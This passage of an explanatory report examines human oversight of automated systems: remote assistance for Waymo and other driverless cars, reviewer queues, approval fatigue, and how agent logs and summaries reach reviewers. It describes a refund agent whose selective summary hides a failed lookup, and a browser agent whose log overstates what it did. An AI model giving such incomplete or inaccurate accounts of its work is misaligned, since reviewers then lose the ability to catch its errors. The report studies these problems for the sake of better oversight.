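Markey's office reported that every company gave an assurance of this kind. Tesla's letter is less explicit than the others. It describes limits on what an assistant can do, such as caps on speed and acceleration, and checks of the connection and the vehicle before the car accepts a command. Those checks would catch a bad connection or a faulty car, but not necessarily advice that is out of date because the traffic has changed.

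Another possible protection is to make commands expire after a set time. May Mobility's letter comes closest to describing this, mentioning controls that prevent the vehicle from carrying out "expired or unauthorized commands". The phrase appears in a passage on cybersecurity, alongside certificates and encryption, so it may mainly concern attackers who record a command and resend it later. May Mobility did not specify how long a command remains valid.

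A vehicle's ability to reject bad advice depends on the kind of advice. A suggested path is relatively easy to check, because the car can compare it with what its sensors detect and wait if something is in the way. An answer to a factual question, such as whether a road is closed, is harder to check. If the software sent the question because its own evidence was unclear, it may have nothing reliable to compare the answer with.

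A correct answer can also go out of date. For example, a car might send a picture of a school bus that is slowing down but has not yet switched on its red lights, and ask whether the bus is signalling. The assistant correctly answers "No", but by then the bus has stopped and put out its stop arm. The car can reject that answer only if its software recognises the stop arm, and it may have asked because its software has trouble doing so.

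### The safe fallback when no answer comes

The vehicle needs a *safe fallback*, a state that a machine enters on its own when no usable human answer arrives in time. The industry calls this state a *minimal risk condition* for vehicles, typically parked at the side of the road or stopped in a reasonably safe place.

Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway, if an assistant fails to respond for any reason. Motional's cars are usually stopped or moving very slowly when they request help. If the connection fails, they hold or move to a safe position, and if nobody can solve the problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars can continue driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Its assistants have instructions to escalate when latency becomes significant. Zoox and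 Nuro also said that their vehicles can reach a safe state without help. May Mobility treated its fallback plans as confidential, and Tesla did not describe any.

Markey's office saw these arrangements as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human information. It also objected that they rely on the assumption that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. The first argument seems weak, because a machine that can stop safely without an answer needs people to continue its journey, but not necessarily to stay safe. The second is stronger, because both Waymo and Tesla evidently expect that a car will sometimes stop where it should not stay. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for cars that have stopped in a traffic lane next to the shoulder, and Tesla justifies direct remote driving partly by the need to move cars out of a "compromising position".

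The fallback also covers only missing answers and broken connections. It does nothing about an answer that arrives promptly and is wrong.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received such an answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus had stopped to pick up children on a street with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

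The Waymo car, with nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none of them identified as driverless, also passed the bus illegally during the stop, and there were no collisions.

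Markey's office asked whether the assistant had received outdated information over a slow connection. The NTSB's preliminary report does not mention latency or explain why the assistant answered "No". Its description suggests that the lights were already flashing and the stop arms already out when the car stopped. If so, any picture taken after the car stopped should have shown them, and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would have made no difference. A much older picture cannot be ruled out as the explanation, because the NTSB has not published the times of the picture, the question or the reply. The picture may also have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread it.

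Whatever the cause, the car did not reject the bad advice. The companies' favourite examples involve an obstacle the sensors can detect, such as the cyclist in Waymo's video. In Austin, the way past the bus was apparently clear, so a collision check would have found no reason to wait. Passing was illegal because of the state of the bus's signals, which was the subject of the car's query.

The car had some evidence of its own, since it had stopped for the bus without help. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars sometimes request confirmation even when they could proceed with confidence. If this was one of those cases, the software overrode a correct judgment because a person contradicted it. If the software was unsure, it had little basis for rejecting the person's answer. The NTSB has not reported how confident the software was.

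The two possible answers also carried different risks. A wrong "Yes" would have made an empty car wait briefly, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. A more cautious design could, for instance, keep the car still until a second person confirms a "No" that conflicts with the car's own cameras.

The letters to Markey do not address these points. Waymo's letter is dated five weeks after the incident but does not discuss it. Markey had asked for details of any crash or near-miss that remote assistance contributed to. Waymo and May Mobility declined to provide them, citing confidentiality, and Motional said it had had no such incidents.

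Waymo's cars had also passed stopped school buses because of faults in their own software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again before it had turned off its signals. Waymo finished updating the affected cars in November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the violations known to the regulator happened after the update. The article does not report how many of the violations involved a remote assistant, so we can't infer from the Austin case how common bad advice is.

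Waymo said in response to the inquiry that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That would be encouraging if it reflects fewer violations, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. By early December 2026, the agency did not appear to have published a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. If that report includes when the car captured the picture the assistant saw, it should be possible to tell whether the "No" came from an old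 view of the bus or a misreading of a current one.

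## Queues, update rates and the number of agents per supervisor

The refund request in the first example waited 90 s before the employee opened it. That wait is hard to predict because it depends on how many requests are ahead in the queue. For a busy reviewer, the wait can triple when the number of requests rises by less than 10%.

### How waiting grows with load

Suppose one employee reviews requests in the order they arrive and clears 30 an hour, so each takes 2 minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and review times also vary at random, engineers call this an M/M/1 queue. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

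mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ).

Here μ is the number of requests the reviewer can clear in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour, not the rate at which accounts change. The last column of the table again assumes one relevant change every ten minutes on average.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Chance of a relevant change before the answer |
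|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 6 min | 38% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 min | 67% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 min | 86% |

The chance of a change before the supervisor answers is m/(1 + m), where m is the average number of changes during the mean wait. This is lower than if every request waited exactly the mean time, because most requests get an answer sooner than that.

At 27 requests an hour, waiting and review together take 20 minutes on average, even though the reviewer is idle for six minutes of every hour. Those idle minutes come when the queue is empty, and the reviewer can't save them for the next busy spell. About 5% of requests take more than an hour. A second reviewer drawing on the same queue would cut the mean to about two and a half minutes, most of it the review itself.

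### Requests that arrive together

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. But agents that use the same model, rules or suppliers often hit the same obstacle at the same time. If 20 requests arrive together at the start of each hour, the supervisor answers the last one after 40 minutes, and the average time to an answer is 21 minutes. If the same 20 requests arrived at random times over the hour, the average would be 6 minutes.

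A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If 60 requests arrive in one hour and the reviewer can clear only 30, the other 30 remain. When arrivals return to 20 an hour, the backlog shrinks by ten an hour, so it takes another three hours to clear.

Requests with a common cause often depend on the same facts. If a shop discovers a faulty batch of lamps, 20 agents may ask for approval of refunds within minutes, and a change in the recall policy would then make all 20 pending requests out of date. A single decision about the batch could also settle all of them if the system grouped them together.

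### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis caused such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, with no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

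The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It does not give the number of confirmation requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't compare the backlog with a queueing model.

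The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), was filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments. It identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The blackout had therefore overloaded a second queue, the hotline people needed to get the cars moved. SFMTA cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

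Phil Koopman called Waymo's management of the surge an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse than a shortage of assistants alone would have. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival makes little sense in such a jam, because a car at the back cannot use its answer until the car in front has moved.

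Smith also questioned whether a car that pauses in an active traffic lane has reached a safe fallback. The objection seems strong, because dozens of cars waiting ten minutes at intersections can block a district, even though one car waiting ten seconds does little harm. Testing the fallback on single cars would not reveal this problem.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. According to its filing, staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had created a system for prioritising operational problems, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

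Marking the region is probably the most useful of these changes, because one decision replaces many nearly identical ones. But it works only for causes someone has foreseen. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might damage roads, signals and phone networks all at once, and the cars would send many different requests.

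A company can also reduce requests for remote help by taking cars off the road before they need it. In November 2026, Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service ahead of a series of storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Its cars had caused some traffic backups during flooding the week before, though Barmann does not link those to slow remote assistance.

### How many agents one person can run

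In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet was on the road. Whether that is enough depends on how often a car needs help and how long each answer takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once *fan-out*, and estimate it from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The estimate is

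fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

An agent that works for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 5, because the supervisor can attend to four other agents during the 8 minutes.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect resembles a communication delay, since in both cases the robot has to operate without new instructions. Methods developed for long delays, such as giving a robot a series of points to drive to, therefore also increase neglect time. But a longer neglect time isn't always better. A robot that drives at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the person can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done.

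Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by letting simulated robots run until they finished or got stuck. The resulting times were too long, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or distrusted the robots and gave them shorter tasks. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the user has to work out which robot needs help and then recall what it was doing.

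The basic formula also ignores waiting time. Five agents that each need 2 minutes of help in every 10 would take up all of the supervisor's time, and they would avoid waiting only if no two needed help at once. Suppose that working times and review times vary at random, and that each agent pauses until it gets its answer. With five agents, on average, an answer takes about 4.5 minutes and 3.2 agents are working. With ten agents, an answer takes about 12 minutes and 4.0 are working. Doubling the number of agents therefore adds less than one working agent, and requests are nearly three times as old by the time they are answered.

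Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the agent with a fan-out of 5 also waits 2 minutes each time, its fan-out falls to 3. Waiting time includes time in the queue and the time before the operator notices that the agent needs help.

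To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Each person used one of four versions of the planning software in two half-hour sessions, one of which required more changes of plan. The drones spent an average of 81.5 s interacting with the operator, 35 s in the queue and 263.7 s waiting for the operator to notice a problem. This last wait made up 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Adding the waits to the formula reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67%, depending on the software.

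Unnoticed problems lowered the estimate least with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 s, but the reduction was still 36%. The software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes did badly in the harder session. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help.

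Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The experiment still shows that ordinary queue statistics miss some of the waiting, because they start counting when a request enters the queue. If an agent does not detect that it needs help, it never sends a request, and its wait is not recorded.

### Why more updates can make the picture older

A supervisor who asks for more frequent updates, hoping to notice problems sooner, can end up with older information. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed this in 2012 in a study of the *age of information*, the age of the newest update received.

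Suppose an agent sends progress reports at random intervals, and the supervisor reads every report in order and takes 2 minutes over each on average. With few reports, the supervisor's picture is old because nothing new has arrived. With very many, it is old because the newest report is waiting behind reports that are already out of date. For an M/M/1 queue, the average age is

average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)),

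where ρ is λ/μ, the share of time the supervisor is busy. The term 1/ρ reflects the gaps between reports and shrinks as they become more frequent. The last term reflects the queue and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

| Reports per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Mean time for one report to get through | Average age of the supervisor's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2.2 min | 22 min |
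| 10 | 33% | 3 min | 8.3 min |
| 16 | 53% | 4.3 min | 7.0 min |
| 20 | 67% | 6 min | 7.7 min |
| 27 | 90% | 20 min | 20 min |
| 29 | 97% | 60 min | 60 min |

The average age of the supervisor's information is lowest when the supervisor is busy about 53% of the time. The information is almost equally old at three reports an hour and at 27, though 27 reports take nine times as much work. The optimum depends on how regularly reports arrive and how much reading times vary, so 53% is not a general staffing rule.

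Much of the problem disappears if each new report replaces any unread one, as on a dashboard that always shows the latest position. The supervisor can then skip the older reports. Requests for approval each need their own answer, but the system can still refresh a request's snapshot while the request waits.

### Sending updates only when something relevant changes

Age of information grows at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. The *age of incorrect information*, which Ali Maatouk and colleagues proposed in 2019, grows only while the receiver's information is wrong and returns to zero when it is correct again. Engineers can also weight errors by how much they matter. Suppose a team has a daily limit of 10 credits, and the supervisor's screen shows one credit less than the team has spent. If the team has spent 4 credits, a transfer of 1 credit remains within the limit despite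 the error. If the team has spent 10, the screen shows 9, and the supervisor could wrongly approve a transfer that exceeds the limit.

This measure favours *event-triggered* updates, which an agent sends when a relevant fact changes instead of at fixed times. If the account in the refund example changes once every ten minutes on average, reports sent every minute will mostly repeat what the reviewer already knows. An event-triggered system would send about a tenth as many reports and deliver the important ones sooner.

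Sending updates only for relevant changes requires someone to define those changes in advance, and a change left off the list will never trigger an update. The reviewer also can't tell whether silence means that nothing relevant has changed or that the connection has failed. A short, regular signal that the system is still running can settle that question without taking up the reviewer's time.

Event-triggered messages are also likely to arrive in bursts. In San Francisco, for example, a car sent a confirmation request only when it was unsure. This saves the assistants a great deal of work on an ordinary day, but during the blackout one event affected hundreds of cars, and the requests peaked when the assistants had the least time to spare. Such a system therefore needs a way to combine messages about the same event.

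### Approving faster to keep up

A reviewer with a growing queue can also spend less time on each request. At 27 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 2 minutes to 1 reduces the mean time to an answer from 20 minutes to less than 2, and the chance of a relevant change before the answer from 67% to about 15%. A manager who watched only the queue and the number of stale approvals would conclude that the reviewer was doing much better work, even if the reviewer had stopped reading the requests.

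*Approval fatigue* means people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many similar requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval can therefore reflect habit rather than trust. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity told US government bodies that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

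Some people respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session. Anthropic similarly found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking more often than new users do, though experience may also have taught them when this is safe.

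In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40 and 67% of permission prompts for actions that went beyond the agent's task, depending on the permission system. The rate was highest among people who had written their own permission rules, but those rules also determined which actions they saw, so the comparison cannot show that writing rules made anyone careless. The figures also do not separate fatigue from other causes of approval, such as not recognising that an action went too far.

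There is still little direct evidence that users of AI agents become less careful as the number of prompts rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect instead. In the model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. Beyond the optimal number, extra requests do more harm by tiring the reviewer than good by catching errors. Because the rate of fatigue is assumed, the result supports the idea of an optimum but does not show where a particular company's optimum lies.

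Queueing theory gives a separate reason to send fewer requests. If software could correctly identify and safely settle a third of the 27 hourly requests, the mean time for the remaining 18 would fall from 20 minutes to 5, even with the supervisor working at the same speed.

### Checking that reviewers still review

Review times can show whether people are keeping up by reading less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's actions become more complex. The clock has to start when the reviewer opens the request, not when the agent sends it, because time in the queue can hide these signs. A request that waits 20 minutes and gets a 5-second glance has a longer total time than one that waits 1 minute and gets a careful 2-minute review.

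A falling rejection rate is another possible warning sign, but it may also mean that the agent has improved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) considers rejections alongside review times and how often reviewers edit proposals. It would classify an agent by how people actually supervise it. If an institution's rules require approval for every important action but the logs show automatic acceptance, the agent counts as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only when uncertain.

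*Seeded test cases* give more direct evidence. A company mixes deliberately wrong proposals with the real ones, counts how many the reviewers reject, and blocks any that are approved before they can do harm. Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a case could be given a break, different duties or more training.

A few tests prove little about a reviewer, because one who misses 20% of wrong proposals still has about an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. More tests also add to the queue. At 27 real requests an hour, adding one test case per hour raises the mean time to an answer from 20 minutes to 30. A company should therefore reduce the load on an overloaded queue before it starts testing the reviewers.

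Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and may stop being informative once people know they are being judged by them. A reviewer who is expected to spend 30 s on each request can open one, look elsewhere for 30 s and then approve it. Seeded cases are harder to pass this way, provided that reviewers cannot tell them from real requests.

All of these measures test whether the reviewer is paying attention, not how old the snapshot is. To test whether approvals based on outdated information get through, a company would have to change a relevant fact after the request appears and see whether anything stops the action.

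## What summaries leave out and how reviewers regain context

A reviewer can read an up-to-date display carefully and still approve the wrong action, because the display leaves out something that happened during the agent's run. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty batch of lamps and asks an agent to refund the buyers. The agent's log looks like this:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Task: refund everyone who bought a lamp from faulty batch 114 |
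| 10:01 | Looked up batch 114 in the warehouse system; no response |
| 10:02 | Tried again; no response; gave up on the batch number |
| 10:03 | Assumed that the shop sold batch 114 in March |
| 10:04 | Selected all 212 lamp orders from March |
| 10:05 | Found no earlier refunds on these orders |
| 10:06 | Prepared 212 refunds of $40, $8,480 in total; asked for approval |

The agent might sum this up as "Found 212 lamp orders with no earlier refund. Prepared a $40 refund for each, $8,480 in total." Or it might write "Could not look up batch 114, so selected all 212 lamp orders from March. Some of these lamps may come from other batches. Refunds of $40 each, $8,480 in total."

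Everything in the shorter summary is true and current, and an employee who reads it has little reason to object. The longer one adds that the agent never found out who bought the faulty lamps. An employee who knew this would wait to approve the refunds until the warehouse system was working again. If only 60 of the 212 lamps came from batch 114, approval would cost the shop $6,080 in unnecessary refunds, and anyone who bought a faulty lamp in April would get nothing. Taking a new snapshot just before payment would not help, because it would still show no earlier refunds for the 212 orders.

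### How a long run becomes a short display

The employee might see the agent's plan, its log, a summary or only a request card. Each one loses something different.

| Display | What the employee sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find the orders from batch 114, check for earlier refunds, refund $40 each" | Everything that went differently, including the failed lookup and the switch to March orders |
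| Action log | All seven entries, or hundreds in a longer run | Any assumption the agent did not record; the entry that matters is also hard to find |
| Agent-written summary | The results and steps the agent selected | Any failure or abandoned step the agent did not select |
| Request card | "Issue 212 refunds, $8,480 in total. Approve?" | How the agent chose the 212 orders |

A reader can miss the important entry even in a complete log. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested language models as monitors that read an agent's record and point out decisions the user should check. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors saw only what came before the objection. On average, three of the models cited at least one of the relevant passages 67% of the time in the shortest third of the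 sessions, but only 42% of the time in the longest third.

The result concerns AI monitors, so we can't infer from it how often people would miss the same decisions. Longer sessions may also have been harder for other reasons. But the monitors were looking specifically for such decisions, and many human users don't. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

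### Plans and test results as shortcuts

Some developers check the plan instead. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Several put a lot of work into drafting a plan with the agent, then assumed that the agent had followed it. One said "I don't care what it does in between" and looked only at the plan and the result.

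In the lamp example, the plan is sensible, but the agent departs from it within two minutes. A reviewer who checked only the plan would approve the refunds. Keeping the plan in view can help. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) did this throughout a task because they did not trust agents to remember the plan. But a visible plan does not show where the agent departed from it.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. But passing tests can be misleading. For another experiment, Sun and colleagues built 500 small code changes that made programs behave differently from their documentation but still pass the existing tests.

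The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but not how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which offer fewer chances to depart from a plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews as a sign that oversight may come to depend on such shortcuts as agents become more capable. That is plausible, but interviews from July and August 2025 cannot confirm it.

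### Testing different displays

A better display might solve the problem of logs that are too long and summaries that leave things out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries.

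In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display. Among runs that finished in time and without technical problems, participant and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

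The failed pizza order shows that a log can also be wrong. The participant had asked for extra items, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the agent had added only two.

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers prepared by hand. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. For each display, two of the three answers were wrong.

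| Display | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments overall | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent had carried out each one properly. The checklist focused on the answer instead. It also listed the agent's assumptions, which helped some participants find errors. However, each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in results.

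For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Mean time per judgment | 233 s | 221 s |
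| Mean time when a participant caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Mean confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary display but accepted with the new one. With the new display, participants' confidence averaged 4.2 when they caught a wrong answer and was higher when they accepted one.

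These differences are uncertain because the study was small. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy, time and overall confidence include no effect, and the interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers only just excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have narrowed the differences in the results, and few people would do this in everyday use.

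In the first study, Magentic-UI needed the user's approval before any irreversible action, and four participants wanted the option to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting. In the second and third studies, participants only judged finished work. None of the three studies tested what happens when the facts change during a review.

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

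Finding the relevant fact is only part of understanding a situation. Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 account defines *situation awareness* as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. An employee might notice the failed lookup in the lamp log without realising that the list therefore includes lamps from other batches. Another might realise this but not foresee that the shop would struggle to get the money back.

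People who do a task themselves build up much of this understanding as they go, but supervisors of automatic systems often don't. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the resulting *out-of-the-loop problem*. Operators become complacent and less vigilant, so when the machine does something unexpected, they may have trouble understanding it or taking back control.

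Better performance can hide a loss of situation awareness. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which people either planned a path themselves or used one that software proposed. They performed better with the software's path but had significantly less situation awareness.

The same review cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies, in which Onnasch and co-workers found that higher levels of automation worsened performance overall.

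Remote assistants for driverless cars start without context because they have not been watching the road. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, they need time to work out why a vehicle is in trouble before they can help. An employee who opens a refund request after an hour of other work is in a similar position. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study said it was hard to go back after not checking something immediately.

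### How long drivers need to regain control

Experiments on partly automated cars give an idea of how long people take to get back into a task. The car drives itself while the driver does something else, then signals the driver to take over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on control transitions. It defines *takeover time* as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 s, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 s. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s.

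Drivers take several seconds to regain good control after they take over from an automated car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 takeovers from two driving-simulator experiments. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone until the car warned them that it would stop driving itself in 5 s. Their steering settled about 8 s after they took over, and their speed after 8 to 10 s. Their heart rate took more than 10 s to settle, and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing when the measurements ended.

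The average takeover time plus the 8 s that steering takes to settle is nearly 11 s. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 38 m before the driver's first input and about 150 m before the steering settles. Many experiments give drivers only 3 to 9 s of warning, which is usually enough for a first input but not for steady driving.

Other measures give longer times. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments by Kim and co-workers in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s on average. In a study by Zhang and co-workers, about a quarter of the drivers struggled for more than five minutes to keep to their lane.

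These figures have limits even for driving. Researchers have studied takeovers mainly in simulators, according to *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, and Liang and colleagues note that times in real cars can differ substantially. Gruden and colleagues counted steering as settled once it no longer differed statistically from later measurements. Their drivers' reasons for taking over included changing lanes and parking, so some of the steering was part of the manoeuvre and not a sign of poor control. Steady steering also doesn't prove that a driver has understood the traffic.

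The drivers' times do not carry over to approvals, because a reviewer reads records while a driver reacts to a moving road. But the difference between responding and understanding probably applies to both. A click 3 s after a request appears shows that the reviewer has responded, but not that the reviewer knows how the agent chose the 212 orders.

This research can also help set time limits for reviewers. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a limit based on the average would give many people too little time. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when the warning comes much too early. Extra time for an approval has another drawback, because the snapshot gets older while the reviewer catches up.

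### Showing what has changed

A reviewer who has seen part of a run should not have to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers felt they had to review all of an agent's code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Three participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one.

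Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, as programmers already do with before-and-after comparisons of code. For the lamp refunds, the most useful comparison would be between the task and the proposed action, which would show that "orders from batch 114" had become "all lamp orders from March". Comparing the customer accounts before and after the refunds would not show this.

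Sun and colleagues tried something similar with Codex, adding reviews that look for unstated choices, changes to the planned approach and conclusions without enough evidence. In five research tasks based on real problems, Codex told the user about the key issue only when these reviews were added. In one task, it had switched to a backup method after a failure, which changed how the experiment was randomised. The researchers chose the five tasks to illustrate the method, so the results do not show how often it would work.

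Scott and co-workers designed two aids for people returning after an interruption and tested them in an interface for supervising several drones. One replayed recent events, and the other showed a timeline with the important events bookmarked. A timeline might work better for supervising agents, because the facts could change again during a replay of a long run.

### Displaying when the agent read each fact

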